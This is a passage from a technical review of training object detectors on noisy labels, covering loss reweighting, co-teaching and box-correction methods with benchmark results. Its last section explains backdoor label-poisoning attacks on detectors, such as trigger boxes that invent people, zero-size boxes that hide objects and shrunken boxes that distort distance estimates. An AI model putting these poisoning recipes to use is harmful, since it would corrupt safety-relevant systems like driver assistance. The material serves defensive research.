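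*Labels Are Not Perfect* (2020), which studies detectors for laser scans, separates a doubtful label from a hard object. The usual loss trains the predicted variance, σ², without any ground truth for it, so the paper gives each annotation its own variance, s², and compares the label's distribution with the predicted one. With a prediction error of d, the loss is lowest at σ² = s² + d², so a doubtful box has less influence even if the object looks easy. The method needs a good estimate of s, which ordinary datasets do not include. *Towards Robust Object Detection* models label noise in RetinaNet with the same variance for all inputs, which can change the balance of the loss but cannot single out a doubtful box.

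### Weakening doubtful negatives

A missing annotation gives the detector a wrong background target, so the remedies all reduce the influence of unlabelled regions. Wu and colleagues weight each background proposal by its highest IoU, o, with an annotated box:

weight = 0.25 + 0.75 · exp(−50 · exp(−20 · o))

Soft sampling weights each background proposal by its overlap with labelled objects. A proposal far from any label gets a low weight because it might contain an overlooked object, while one that partly overlaps a labelled object is probably a bad fit and keeps nearly its full weight. The weight is 0.25 at an overlap of 0 or 0.1, 0.55 at 0.2 and 0.91 at 0.3. The method would help less in a pile of apples, where an unlabelled apple can overlap its labelled neighbour and so keep a high weight.

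If 40% of similar objects are unlabelled and background targets have a weight of 0.25, cross-entropy is lowest at a score of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 0.86, compared with 0.60 at full weight. In the PASCAL VOC test described earlier, with half of the annotations removed, soft sampling reached an AP of 73.5, recovering 4.4 of the 5.4 points lost to wrong background targets. With 30% removed, it recovered 1.5 of 2.5 points. On OpenImages, where many labels are already missing, the gain was over 3 points.

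Dropping the doubtful regions altogether works less well. When Wu and colleagues took negatives only from areas near labelled objects, AP was 71.4 with half of the annotations removed. With 30% removed it was 74.7, two points lower than with ordinary training, probably because the detector was trained on too little real background.

Zhang and colleagues go further with their background recalibration loss for RetinaNet, which applies to anchors whose IoU with every annotated box is below 0.1. If such an anchor has an object score below 0.5, the loss is the usual focal loss for background. Above 0.5, it is the focal loss for an object, so training raises the score further. The table shows how strongly each rule pushes down the raw output of an unlabelled candidate far from any annotation, with negative values where the rule pushes it up.

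| Rule | Score 0.9 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Cross-entropy with soft sampling | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 1.10 | 0.48 | 0.003 |
| Background recalibration | −0.003 | −0.16 | 0.003 |

With recalibration, training no longer suppresses a clear but unlabelled object. But if a patch of real background scores 0.6, training reinforces the mistake, and more strongly than it supports the clear object. When Zhang and colleagues extended the reversal to lower object scores, training became unstable and failed. An earlier paper, *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (2014), also relied on the network's own output, using a detector's current predictions to adjust its confidence targets.

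Most of the gain from recalibration comes from simply lowering the weight on doubtful anchors. Zhang and colleagues kept only one annotation per image in PASCAL VOC, removing 65% of them, and RetinaNet's AP at an IoU of 0.5 dropped to 59.8. Reversing the loss at full weight raised AP to 60.8. Also reducing the weight to a tenth raised it to 66.1, while a weight of a hundredth gave only 63.1. On COCO with half of the boxes removed, the full method raised AP from 23.7 to 32.7. With complete labels, it lowered AP by 0.7 points on COCO and 1.5 points on PASCAL VOC, so it makes sense only if many annotations are missing.

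Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, do not judge individual regions. They treat the unlabelled ones as a mixture of background and overlooked objects, and subtract the share of the loss that the objects should account for:

L = π · P₁ + max(0, U₀ − π · P₀)

- π is the share of all regions that contain an object.
- P₁ is the average loss of labelled objects with "object" as the target, and P₀ their average loss with "background" as the target.
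- U₀ is the average loss of unlabelled regions with "background" as the target.

Suppose 10% of the unlabelled regions contain an object and score 0.9, while the rest are background and score 0.1. U₀ is then 0.1 × 2.30 + 0.9 × 0.105 = 0.325. If labelled objects also score 0.9, π · P₀ is 0.23, and the remaining 0.095 is the real background's contribution. The max keeps the difference from becoming negative when the network overfits.

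The calculation works only if the labelled objects resemble the unlabelled ones. If annotators miss only distant pedestrians, which score lower than near ones, it subtracts the wrong amount. The calculation also requires π, which changes as the detector learns. Yang and colleagues estimate π during training as the share of sampled proposals with an object score of at least 0.5, smoothed over many images.

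On PASCAL VOC and COCO, this loss beat the ordinary one over a wide range of missing labels, and it gained 0.2 to 0.3 points even with the full original labels. But Yang and colleagues changed only the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN, and Wu and colleagues had found that missing labels do little harm to that stage. Yang and colleagues also found that, for a fixed number of annotations, ordinary training on fewer, completely labelled images gave better results than either loss on more, partly labelled images.

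The loss can use a more specific rule when we know which classes lack labels, for example when a detector is learning new classes from images in which nobody marked the old ones. *Modeling Missing Annotations for Incremental Learning in Object Detection* (2022) changes the target for an unlabelled region from "background" to "background or an old class". If a region scores 0.90 for "dog", an old class, and 0.08 for background, the ordinary loss is −log 0.08 = 2.5 and the new loss is −log(0.90 + 0.08) = 0.02.

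### Focal loss with deleted boxes

*Effect of Label Noise on Robustness of Deep Neural Network Object Detectors* (Adhikari, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2021) compares cross-entropy with focal loss when boxes are deleted from the training data. Focal loss was more sensitive to missing labels, but a higher γ made it more robust, and with well-chosen settings the detectors tolerated up to 50% missing labels. *Computer Assisted Image Labeling for Object Detection Using Deep Learning* (Adhikari, 2022) describes this as a study of one-stage detectors, so the results may not apply to designs like Faster R-CNN, which sample their negatives.

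Unlabelled objects contribute a large share of the focal loss, which is consistent with its greater sensitivity. The benefit of a higher γ is harder to explain, because raising γ increases that share. One reason may be that a higher γ also shrinks the gradient for candidates with middling scores. For an unlabelled object with a score of 0.6, the gradient with respect to the logit is 0.48 at γ = 2 and 0.19 at γ = 5. Raising γ would still not restore the scores. With 20% of annotations missing and equal weights on positives and negatives, the score that minimises the expected loss falls from 0.63 at γ = 2 to 0.56 at γ = 5. A detector could therefore keep its AP and still report fewer objects at a fixed threshold.

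### Training on several opinions

Soft labels, the vote shares of several annotators, can replace the single annotated class as the target. With y_k as the share of votes for class k, cross-entropy becomes:

CE = −Σ y_k · log p_k

For a vehicle with vote shares of 0.8 for "car" and 0.2 for "van", the loss is lowest when the network predicts those scores. Training on one randomly chosen annotator's label per object would give the same scores on average over many similar vehicles, but a network can memorise the individual labels. Soft labels reduce this randomness, although with 11 independent votes, a share of 0.8 still has a standard error of 0.12.

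Flip-tolerant losses suppress the annotator disagreement that soft labels are meant to preserve. If 80% of annotators label a vehicle "car" and the loss for each class is weighted by its share of the votes, generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 is lowest when the predicted probability of "car" is 0.99, because it discounts the minority votes. That is appropriate if the other 20% were careless, but not if the vehicle is hard to classify. Focal loss has the opposite effect and favours predictions less confident than the vote shares.

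This may partly explain why Penquitt and colleagues got mixed results when they trained detectors on vote shares. Detectors with IoU-scaled targets have a further problem. Multiplying a vote share of 0.8 by an IoU of 0.82 would give a target of 0.66, from which the detector could not learn whether the class or the box was in doubt. Ordinary AP does not reward accurate shares either, so Penquitt and colleagues also propose a version that compares predictions with soft labels. Votes help only with objects that someone has marked, so an overlooked object still counts as background.

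## Can a detector select or correct labels while it trains?

A detector can find some wrong labels during training because they conflict with what it has learned from the other labels. Some methods leave the suspect labels out of the loss, and others rewrite them. In simulations with heavy noise, both approaches have recovered much of the lost accuracy. But gains on hand-drawn boxes have been small, and in the one independent comparison, a method for repairing boxes did worse than ordinary training.

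### Why a small loss suggests a clean label

Neural networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise individual examples. If thousands of dogs are labelled "dog" and a few are labelled "cat", the loss on the "dog" labels falls early in training, while the loss on the "cat" labels stays high until the network memorises those images. In small-loss selection, the program therefore ranks the labels by loss after some initial training and then trains only on those with the lowest loss. Chadwick and Newman add the condition that fewer than half of the labels are wrong, because otherwise the errors would form the dominant pattern.

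This condition has to hold for each group of similar objects, not just for the dataset as a whole. If annotators miss 60% of distant pedestrians, a detector trained with cross-entropy settles at a score of 0.4 for all of them. The labelled pedestrians then have a loss of 0.92 and the unlabelled ones 0.51, so small-loss selection discards the correct labels first.

Correct labels for difficult objects can also have a high loss. If sofas make up 1% of the annotations and the network has not learned them yet, a program that discards the 20% of annotations with the highest loss could remove every sofa. Similarly, correct boxes around small objects can have a high box loss. A prediction that is 2 pixels off on a correctly labeled 20-pixel object has the same IoU loss as a 10-pixel annotation error causes on a 100-pixel object.

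A detector trained on misplaced boxes may never reach the stage of memorising the errors. Wang and colleagues trained detectors on COCO boxes with random errors and measured the loss against both these boxes and the originals, which were not used for training. Both losses kept falling, and the loss against the original boxes was always lower. The predictions were therefore closer to the original boxes than to the altered ones, which suggests that they could help to correct the annotations.

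### Two networks that filter labels for each other

Han, Yao and colleagues designed co-teaching for image classifiers in 2018. Two networks with different random starting weights process the same images, and each selects the labels with the lowest loss for the other to train on. Training begins with all the labels, then gradually raises the discarded share to the estimated share of wrong labels. If this share rises too slowly, the networks memorise errors before they are excluded, but if it rises too quickly, labels are discarded before the losses distinguish correct ones from wrong ones.

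This method discards whole images, including their correct labels, when applied to detection unchanged. Chadwick and Newman therefore select by object. They first ranked all the losses for positive and negative predictions together, but training became unstable. Both networks could predict background everywhere and exclude every positive as a suspected error without increasing the loss. Chadwick and Newman then ranked three groups separately: the class losses of positives, the class losses of hard negatives, and the box losses. This always keeps some losses from positives and allows a different discard rate for each group.

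Selecting by object also reduces the effect of chance variation in the number of errors per batch. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong, and the program always identifies them but discards exactly a quarter of each batch. With eight images and one label per image, about 8% of the labels it keeps are still wrong on average, because some batches contain more than two errors. With seven objects per image and independent errors, this falls to about 3%.

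The table shows the AP for cars on KITTI. The same network reached 0.629 with clean labels.

| Errors added to the training labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching by image | Co-teaching by object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong classes in 25% of images | 0.506 | 0.617 | 0.613 |
| Wrong classes in 50% of images | 0.385 | 0.342 | 0.456 |
| Misplaced, missing and spurious boxes, 25% each | 0.457 | 0.527 | 0.666 |
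| Misplaced, missing and spurious boxes, 50% each | 0.317 | 0.368 | 0.605 |

In the second row, half of the images have each class replaced with the next one on the list, so correct and wrong labels are about equally common. Selection by image made the detector worse there, as expected from the condition on the share of errors. The score of 0.666 is higher than with clean labels, but Chadwick and Newman did not find this advantage in other measures.

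The gains were smaller with real labelling errors. Chadwick and Newman labelled 17,553 road scenes with an existing detector, using a zoom camera to help with distant vehicles. On a hand-labelled test set, AP was 0.302 with ordinary training, 0.321 with selection by image and 0.327 with selection by object. They suspect co-teaching may help less as datasets grow.

### Labels from a vision-language model

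Vision-language models can find objects from a text description, so they can label images without human annotators. In 2025, Bhaskar and colleagues used one such model, OWLv2, to label three sets of driving scenes, then trained the smaller and faster YOLOv5 on these labels, which they call pseudo-labels.

Two YOLOv5 networks trained together using a version of per-object co-teaching. Each network trains on the positive predictions for which the other network has the lowest sum of box loss and class loss. The share of positive predictions discarded rises from 0 to 20% over the first 150 of 300 epochs. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5, measured against human labels. ACDC contains scenes in fog, rain and other difficult conditions, and BDD100K is a larger driving dataset.

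| Detector and training | KITTI | ACDC | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 itself | 32.3 | 18.8 | 30.8 |
| YOLOv5, ordinary training on pseudo-labels | 31.1 | 20.1 | 32.1 |
| YOLOv5, co-teaching by image | 39.4 | 23.1 | 36.9 |
| YOLOv5, co-teaching by object | 46.6 | 27.3 | 43.2 |
| YOLOv5, trained on human labels | 90.3 | 29.6 | 51.9 |

With per-object co-teaching, YOLOv5 clearly outperformed the model that had labelled its training data. Some of the gain may come from longer training, since the ordinary run made only 200 passes over the data. On ACDC, the result is close to the one with human labels, but human labels did not help much there either. On KITTI, it is still 44 points below the result with human labels.

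One likely reason for this gap is that the filter ranks only positive predictions. It can drop a spurious or misplaced box, but it cannot remove the background target from a car that OWLv2 missed. Chadwick and Newman's version can remove that target because it also discards hard negatives with a high loss.

The loss used for ranking strongly affects the results. On KITTI, selection by box and class loss together gave an AP of 46.6. Adding the objectness loss, which Bhaskar and colleagues consider too sensitive to background, lowered it to 43.8. Selection by box loss alone gave 31.5. Selection by class loss alone gave 4.5, perhaps because the lowest class losses mostly belong to the most common class.

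### When there are no clean labels to select

Selection works only if enough labels are correct. Liu and colleagues simulated noise by adding a random error to every box. Co-teaching raised the AP of Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC from 42.5 to only 43.7 with errors of up to 40%, and slightly lowered AP with errors of up to 10% or 20%.

In *Towards Noise-resistant Object Detection with Noisy Annotations*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found the same difference in a single experiment. When 40% of the classes were wrong and the boxes correct, co-teaching raised AP from 69.3 to 74.1. When the classes were correct and every box had errors of up to 40%, co-teaching raised AP only from 59.3 to 60.6. Their method, which rewrites the labels, reached 77.7 with the wrong classes and 71.9 with the wrong boxes.

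### Moving the box, then changing the class

Li and colleagues designed their method for data with both wrong classes and misplaced boxes. Both errors raise the classification loss, so a high loss doesn't show which one is present. Each correction also depends on the other, because the network needs a well-placed box to recognise the object, and Faster R-CNN needs the right class to choose among its class-specific box corrections. Their method therefore moves the box first, without using its class label.

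The detector is a Faster R-CNN with two detection heads, which are copies of the part that predicts classes and box corrections. They share the same backbone but start from different random values and train on different samples of proposals. After a period of ordinary training, the program does the following for each batch of images:

1. It computes both heads' class probabilities, p₁ and p₂, for the image region inside each annotated box b.
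2. It moves the box one step in the direction that lowers L(b) = ‖p₁ − p₂‖² + 0.1 · (p₁ + p₂).
3. If both heads give a region a background probability above 0.9, it deletes the annotation as a spurious box.
4. It averages the two heads' class probabilities for the moved box with the annotated class, and sharpens the result.
5. It moves the box again, by half of the average correction that the heads predict for the class with the highest score in the new label.
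6. It trains the network on the corrected annotations.

The formula in step 2 is based on the assumption that two different classifier heads will agree if a box fits one object closely. For example, if a box cuts through a dog, one head might give probabilities of 0.5 for dog, 0.1 for cat and 0.4 for background, while the other gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The squared differences sum to 0.08 and the background term adds 0.08, for a total of 0.16. If the box moves onto the dog and the probabilities, in the same order, change to 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.85, 0.08, 0.07, the total falls to 0.016. Without the background term, the box could settle on a piece of road that both heads confidently classify as background.

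Agreement between the heads adds useful information. With box errors of up to 40% and correct class labels, AP was 59.3 without correction, 63.2 when the program only lowered the background probability, and 67.8 with the full formula. The method works less well on boxes that contain several objects of the same class, and it sometimes fails to extend a box over the whole object.

For step 4, suppose the dog is labeled "cat" and both heads give 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cat. Averaging these predictions with the annotation gives (0.9 + 0.9 + 0)/3 = 0.6 for dog and (0.1 + 0.1 + 1)/3 = 0.4 for cat. Sharpening raises each value to the power 2.5 and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives 0.73 for dog and 0.27 for cat. With only two candidate classes, the heads' average score for dog must exceed 0.75 to outweigh the annotation.

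Li and colleagues' method raised AP on PASCAL VOC from 50.0 to 69.1 when 40% of the class labels were wrong and the boxes had errors of up to 40%. Part of this gain is unrelated to wrong labels, because AP also rose from 78.2 to 80.1 on the original annotations. They credit most of that 1.9-point increase to the soft class labels. The method cannot add a missing annotation, since every step starts from an existing box.

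### What the later methods trust

Later box-correction methods assume that the annotated class is right. They differ mainly in the evidence they use to move the box.

OA-MIL, the method of Liu and colleagues, relies on the classifier's score, because they had found that classification stays accurate when boxes are misplaced. It treats each object as a bag of candidate boxes and selects the one with the highest score, s, for the annotated class. The new target is a mixture of this box and the annotation:

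new box = φ · selected box + (1 − φ) · annotated box, with φ = min(s^7.5, 0.85)

If the annotation is 20 pixels off and the selected box fits exactly, a score of 0.9 gives the selected box a weight of φ = 0.45 and reduces the error to 11 pixels. The annotation always keeps a weight of at least 15%. OA-MIL uses the new box both to choose positive predictions and to compute the box loss, so it can correct some of the wrong background targets that a misplaced box causes.

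A high class score does not guarantee a good box. *Spatial Self-Distillation for Object Detection with Inaccurate Bounding Boxes* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways that relying on the score can fail. The selected box can drift to a neighbouring object of the same class, the average of several high-scoring boxes can cover a group of objects, and a box around an animal's face may score higher than one around the whole animal.

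SSD-Det (unrelated to the detector SSD) adds two signals about position. One part of the network learns to move candidate boxes towards the annotations. Because it learns from many annotations, the more accurate ones can help correct the others. Another part predicts each candidate's IoU with a particular object, and the method multiplies this prediction by the class score. The same candidate can receive different IoU predictions for two neighbouring people, which helps keep their boxes separate.

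Wang and colleagues use a separate teacher detector, which they first train on the noisy labels and then freeze. The program averages the annotation with the teacher's many overlapping predictions, following a formula from Bayesian estimation. For the left edge, it is:

l_corrected = (l* + Σ δᵢ · lᵢ) / (1 + Σ δᵢ)

Here l* is the annotated edge and lᵢ is the edge in prediction i. The weight δᵢ is the prediction's score for the annotated class multiplied by a factor that grows with the prediction's IoU with the annotated box. If the annotated edge is 20 pixels off and ten predicted edges, each with a weight of 0.5, are 5 pixels off, the corrected edge is 7.5 pixels off. A new student detector then trains on the corrected boxes.

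The IoU factor keeps out predictions for other objects, and without it AP fell to 0.1. But the factor also limits the correction of large errors, because it shrinks as the prediction overlaps less with the annotation. In one version, it is 0.67 at an IoU of 0.8 and only 0.08 at an IoU of 0.5.

The three methods so far take all their evidence from networks trained on the noisy boxes. *FMG-Det* (Hannan, Doster and colleagues, 2025) instead uses two large pre-trained models. Segment Anything (SAM) outlines objects, and CLIP measures how well an image matches a text. For each annotation, SAM produces several outlines, using both the noisy box and its centre point as prompts. FMG-Det scores each outline by averaging SAM's confidence and CLIP's match with the class name, then draws a new box around the best one. If the new box hardly overlaps the original, FMG-Det keeps the original.

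The program makes these corrections once, before training. During training, a small network chooses how to mix the original and corrected boxes for each object, and OA-MIL then refines the result. According to *Supplementary FMG-Det*, the paper's appendix, the corrections before training account for most of the gain. With box errors of up to 40%, they raised AP on PASCAL VOC from 44.3 to 66.1, and the full method reached 69.3. SAM may work less well on specialised images such as medical scans. If the original box misses its object completely, SAM may outline a neighbouring object or part of the background.

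### How much accuracy the methods recover

The next table shows results at high noise levels. Only rows with the same letter are comparable, because the tests differ in training data, detector and type of error. The last column shows how much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels each method recovered. PASCAL VOC and test H use AP at an IoU of 0.5, and COCO uses AP averaged over the usual ten IoU thresholds.

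| Test | Dataset and errors | Method | Ordinary training | With method | Clean labels | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | VOC 2007: centre and size of every box off by up to 40% | OA-MIL | 44.3 | 63.4 | 77.3 | 58% |
| A | Same | SSD-Det | 44.3 | 67.5 | 77.3 | 70% |
| A | Same | FMG-Det | 44.3 | 69.3 | 77.3 | 76% |
| B | VOC 2007 and 2012: all box coordinates off by up to 40%, 40% wrong classes | Two-step correction | 50.0 | 69.1 | 78.2 | 68% |
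| C | COCO: same errors as A | OA-MIL | 8.5 | 16.1 | 37.7 | 26% |
| C | Same | SSD-Det | 8.5 | 27.1 | 37.7 | 64% |
| C | Same | FMG-Det | 8.5 | 26.9 | 37.7 | 63% |
| D | COCO: same errors as B | Two-step correction | 10.3 | 21.2 | 31.4 | 52% |
| E | COCO: normally distributed box errors, standard deviation 10% | Bayesian correction of FCOS | 33.6 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 38% |
| F | COCO: all four kinds of error, 20% each | OA-MIL | 26.6 | 24.7 | 37.4 | −18% |
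| F | Same | Soft Teacher | 26.6 | 29.0 | 37.4 | 22% |
| G | KITTI cars: misplaced, missing and spurious boxes, 50% each | Per-object co-teaching | 31.7 | 60.5 | 62.9 | 92% |
| H | KITTI: labels from OWLv2 | Per-object co-teaching | 31.1 | 46.6 | 90.3 | 26% |

Tests A and C come from Hannan and colleagues, who reran OA-MIL and SSD-Det under the same conditions as their own method. The clean score in C is calculated from the average losses they report. Every box in test A was wrong, but many in test G were untouched, so the 92% in G does not show that co-teaching is the best method.

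The ranking of the methods also depends on the noise level. Hannan and colleagues judge FMG-Det mainly by its average loss over six levels, from no error to errors of up to 100%. By that measure, FMG-Det loses 14.4 points and SSD-Det loses 21.3. But half of those levels are above 40%, where boxes can lie almost entirely off their objects. Over the three lower levels, SSD-Det is slightly ahead, with an average difference from clean training of 4.0 points against 4.6 for FMG-Det. With accurate boxes, FMG-Det reaches 75.7 and ordinary training reaches 77.3.

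FMG-Det also falls behind SSD-Det at moderate noise when there are few examples. With ten labelled examples per new class and errors of up to 40%, FMG-Det had an AP of 44.5, compared with 50.1 for SSD-Det. Hannan and colleagues suggest that small mistakes by SAM matter more when there are few other examples to balance them.

The benefits are modest on boxes drawn by people. Bayesian correction raised AP by 0.4 points for FCOS and 0.3 for Faster R-CNN on the 12,000 COCO images with loosely drawn boxes. Those boxes had lowered the two detectors' AP by 1.6 and 1.5 points, respectively, on a different test set.

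Liu and colleagues tested OA-MIL on photographs of wheat, training with the original boxes, about 20% of which were inaccurate, and with a corrected version. OA-MIL raised Faster R-CNN's accuracy on the test images from 0.509 to 0.526 with the original boxes and from 0.511 to 0.530 with the corrected ones. Because the two gains were about the same, little of the improvement can come from repairing inaccurate boxes.

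### An independent test with all four errors

Ryoo and colleagues tested OA-MIL and Soft Teacher in the combined setting of their benchmark. Soft Teacher comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a detector trains on both labelled and unlabelled images. According to Wu and colleagues, a teacher network proposes labels for a student network, and the method selects among them by their class scores and by how much a predicted box varies when the input box shifts slightly.

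| AP of Faster R-CNN on COCO | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.7 | 33.1 | 29.9 | 26.6 |
| OA-MIL | 34.2 | 32.1 | 28.9 | 24.7 |
| Soft Teacher | 36.0 | 33.8 | 31.6 | 29.0 |

OA-MIL lowered AP at every rate. Ryoo and colleagues explain that it mainly corrects misplaced boxes, which are only one of the four errors. In their benchmark, misplaced boxes alone lowered AP by only 2.0 points at a rate of 20%, so even correcting them perfectly could not have raised AP much. This explains why OA-MIL would help little, but not why it lowered AP. One possible cause is that OA-MIL relies on the class label being correct. For a dog labelled "cat", it selects the candidate box that looks most like a cat, which may contain part of the dog or a real cat nearby.

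Ryoo and colleagues included Soft Teacher because they expected it to help with missing annotations, since a teacher can propose a label where there is none. At a rate of 20%, it gained 2.4 points, more than the 1.3 points lost when missing annotations are the only error. Either missing annotations do more harm in combination with other errors, or Soft Teacher also reduces the effect of those errors. Soft Teacher still recovered less than a quarter of the lost accuracy. The table gives no margins of error, and two methods are too few to judge correction during training in general. The benchmark did not include SSD-Det, Bayesian correction or the two-step method, which also handles wrong classes.

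### When a detector confirms its own mistakes

A detector that corrects its own training labels can add mistakes to them. Suppose a sofa is correctly labeled, but both heads in Li and colleagues' method give it a probability of 0.9 for "chair" and 0.1 for "sofa". By the same calculation as for the dog, the new label is 0.73 "chair". Training on this label makes the heads more confident in the mistake, and the next correction moves further from the truth. This is most likely for rare classes and unusual views, where the detector makes more mistakes.

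Wang and colleagues observed a related failure when they let a detector correct its own box labels during training. The corrected boxes were closer to the original boxes than the noisy annotations were, but late in training AP was no higher than without correction. They suspect that a single prediction came to dominate the average. The corrected label would then be almost a copy of that prediction, and the loss would provide little training signal. They therefore froze the teacher so that it could not adapt to labels it had changed itself.

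A second network or head offers some protection against a detector confirming its own mistakes, because the two may make different ones. With 40% of class labels wrong and box errors of up to 40%, correcting labels with one head gave an AP of 65.3 on PASCAL VOC, and using two heads gave 66.0. Moving the boxes according to agreement between the heads added another 3.1 points. The difference between one and two heads is small, perhaps because self-confirmation was mild in this test or because two heads with a shared backbone still make many of the same mistakes.

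Adding more networks does not help if they all learn from the same systematic error. If annotators label every cranberry "apple", two networks will both learn to predict "apple", and the label will have a small loss in both. SAM and CLIP did not learn from these annotations, so they might not repeat the error, but FMG-Det uses them only to move the box. CLIP compares each outline with the word "apple" and not with any other word that might fit better.

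### Why a small clean set still matters

Most of these methods train without clean labels, but they often need some to choose their settings. Li and colleagues set the size of the box correction and several other values by testing on clean annotations for 10% of the training data. Liu and colleagues chose one of OA-MIL's weights separately for each dataset and noise level. Chadwick and Newman estimated the share of wrong labels by looking at examples, and say that their method improves results only after several settings are tuned.

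Testing on noisy labels can lead to choosing the wrong training method. Co-teaching by image had a lower AP than ordinary training on Chadwick and Newman's machine-labelled test images (0.517 against 0.528), but a higher AP on the hand-labelled images (0.321 against 0.302). A detector may score higher on machine-made test labels by reproducing the errors in its training labels. The hand-labelled images also contained many more very small objects, so the choice of images may explain part of the reversal.

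Clean labels can also help directly in training. Bhaskar and colleagues replaced some of OWLv2's labels on KITTI with human ones and kept using per-object co-teaching:

| Share of human labels | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP at an IoU of 0.5 | 46.6 | 49.4 | 58.0 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 77.8 |

The first 10% of human labels added 11 points, most of co-teaching's gain over ordinary training. Bhaskar and colleagues explain that OWLv2 had failed to label some kinds of object, which the detector could then learn from a few human examples. They did not train a detector on the human labels alone, so the experiment does not show how much the remaining 75% of machine-made labels contributed to the final score.

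## What can someone who poisons the labels achieve?

An attacker who edits a small share of the training labels can make a detector report an object that is not there, give an object the wrong class, draw its box too small, or miss it. In published tests, invented objects appeared more than 90% of the time. How reliably an attacker can make objects disappear depends heavily on the detector, and some early measurements overstated it. All of these results come from researchers who attacked detectors they had trained themselves, so they don't measure how often such attacks happen in practice.

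A trigger changes which scores minimize the loss. If 5% of dogs are randomly labeled "person", cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives each dog a score of 0.95 for "dog". If exactly those 5% carry a trigger, the network can distinguish them, and the loss is lowest at a score of 1 for "dog" without the trigger and 1 for "person" with it. The network can learn to respond to the trigger without losing accuracy on clean images.

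### Four goals and the edits behind them

Chan and colleagues defined four goals and edited COCO's labels for each, with "person" as the target class. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the detector does what the attacker wanted.

| Goal | Edit to a poisoned image's labels | Resulting error | Images poisoned | ASR, Faster R-CNN | ASR, YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented object | Add a "person" box around the trigger | Spurious box | 10% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
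| One object misclassified | Change the class of an object with a trigger, keep its box | Wrong class | 30% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
| All objects misclassified | Change every class in the image, keep the boxes | Wrong class | 30% | 47.4% | 48.5% |
| Object gone | Delete the box of a person with a trigger | Missing annotation | 20% | 80.0% | 57.4% |

An added box gives the candidates around the trigger "person" as their class target and the edges of a nonexistent person as their box targets. The network only has to recognise the trigger, whatever surrounds it, which may be why this attack works best.

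Changing an object's label to "person" alters only the class target in these two detectors, so the loss rewards a high "person" score on a correctly placed box. When a single trigger is meant to change the predicted class of every object in the image, a candidate's class score has to depend on a pattern that may be far from it, and the attack success rate (ASR) is lower.

Deleting a person's box trains the network to give that person a low score even though their features are visible. Chan and colleagues counted a person as gone if the score fell from above 0.5 to below it. Those people's scores averaged below 0.22 with the trigger and above 0.75 without it. The same trigger made fewer than 5% of people disappear on clean detectors, so covering part of the person does not explain the result.

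Making objects disappear also requires many examples of the target class. When the target was "sheep", the attacker could poison only 1% of the images, and the attack success rate against Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC was 37.2%, compared with 67.3% when the target was people. The attack that makes the detector report nonexistent sheep still succeeded 98.7% of the time.

*DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the list to six goals by splitting misclassification, disappearance and invention into attacks on a chosen class and attacks on any class.

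### A box with no width or height

Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, aimed to make detectors miss objects of any class. They kept the class and centre of each poisoned annotation but set its width and height to zero.

The effect of a zero-area box on the loss depends on the detector. In FCOS, no grid point lies inside the box, so the object has no positive points, as if someone had deleted the label. In Faster R-CNN, every anchor has an IoU of 0 with the box, and the width target log(w/w_a) has no finite value at w = 0. The training program therefore has to drop the box or replace the zero with a small number.

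DETR-type detectors require no minimum overlap for matching, so the Hungarian algorithm can still match one prediction to an annotation whose box has collapsed to a point. The loss then trains the detector to predict the correct class and the collapsed box. This box has an IoU of 0 with the object, so an evaluation counts the object as missed even if the detector still outputs "dog" there.

Luo and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data and measured AP on COCO images in which the objects carried triggers. Compared with clean versions of the same detectors, poisoning lowered AP from 35.2 to 10.6 for Faster R-CNN, from 35.7 to 7.7 for Sparse R-CNN, and from 39.2 to 13.5 for TOOD. On ordinary images, it lowered AP by at most one point.

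A low AP doesn't prove that objects have disappeared, because duplicates, badly placed boxes and wrong classes lower it too. In *BadDet+* (January 2026), Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues repeated the attack and counted how many objects the detector no longer reported under their true class at an IoU of 0.5.

| Zero-size boxes on COCO | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP on images with triggers | 4.9 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
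| Objects gone (ASR) | 28.65% | 44.36% | 97.89% |
| Objects gone when the attacker deletes the boxes instead | 35.13% | 39.65% | 97.43% |

The attacked FCOS detector still found 71% of the objects, even though the attack looks almost perfect when measured by AP. Dunnett and colleagues saw duplicate detections and "phantom" boxes near the objects, which they attribute to the zero-size labels. They also compute AP with a trigger on every object, but compute the ASR with a trigger on only one object at a time.

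In the repeat, Faster R-CNN's AP on clean images fell from 37.0 to 20.4, whereas Luo and colleagues had reported a loss of half a point. Dunnett and colleagues also give the original poisoning rate as 25%, when it was 5%. A higher poisoning rate could explain some of the lost accuracy, but it would be an unlikely reason for the attack to fail.

### Boxes that are slightly too small

Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *ShrinkBox*, changed only the coordinates. Their target was a driver-assistance system that estimates the distance to a car mainly from the size of its box. They fitted the formula d = k/h + c to KITTI, where d is the distance in metres and h the height of the box. They then shrank each poisoned box until the formula put the car 5 metres further away, and reduced the width in proportion. It follows that:

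new height / old height = (d − c) / (d − c + 5)

If c is close to 0, the box around a car 10 metres away keeps 67% of its height, and the box around a car 45 metres away keeps 90%. If the new box lies inside the old one, their IoU is the square of the height ratio, which is 0.44 for the nearer car and 0.81 for the farther one.

The class target is still "car", so the classification loss still trains the network to detect the car. The box loss is lowest when the network predicts a smaller box whenever the trigger is present. The errors in the poisoned labels all make the box smaller, so they don't cancel the way random errors in box size partly would.

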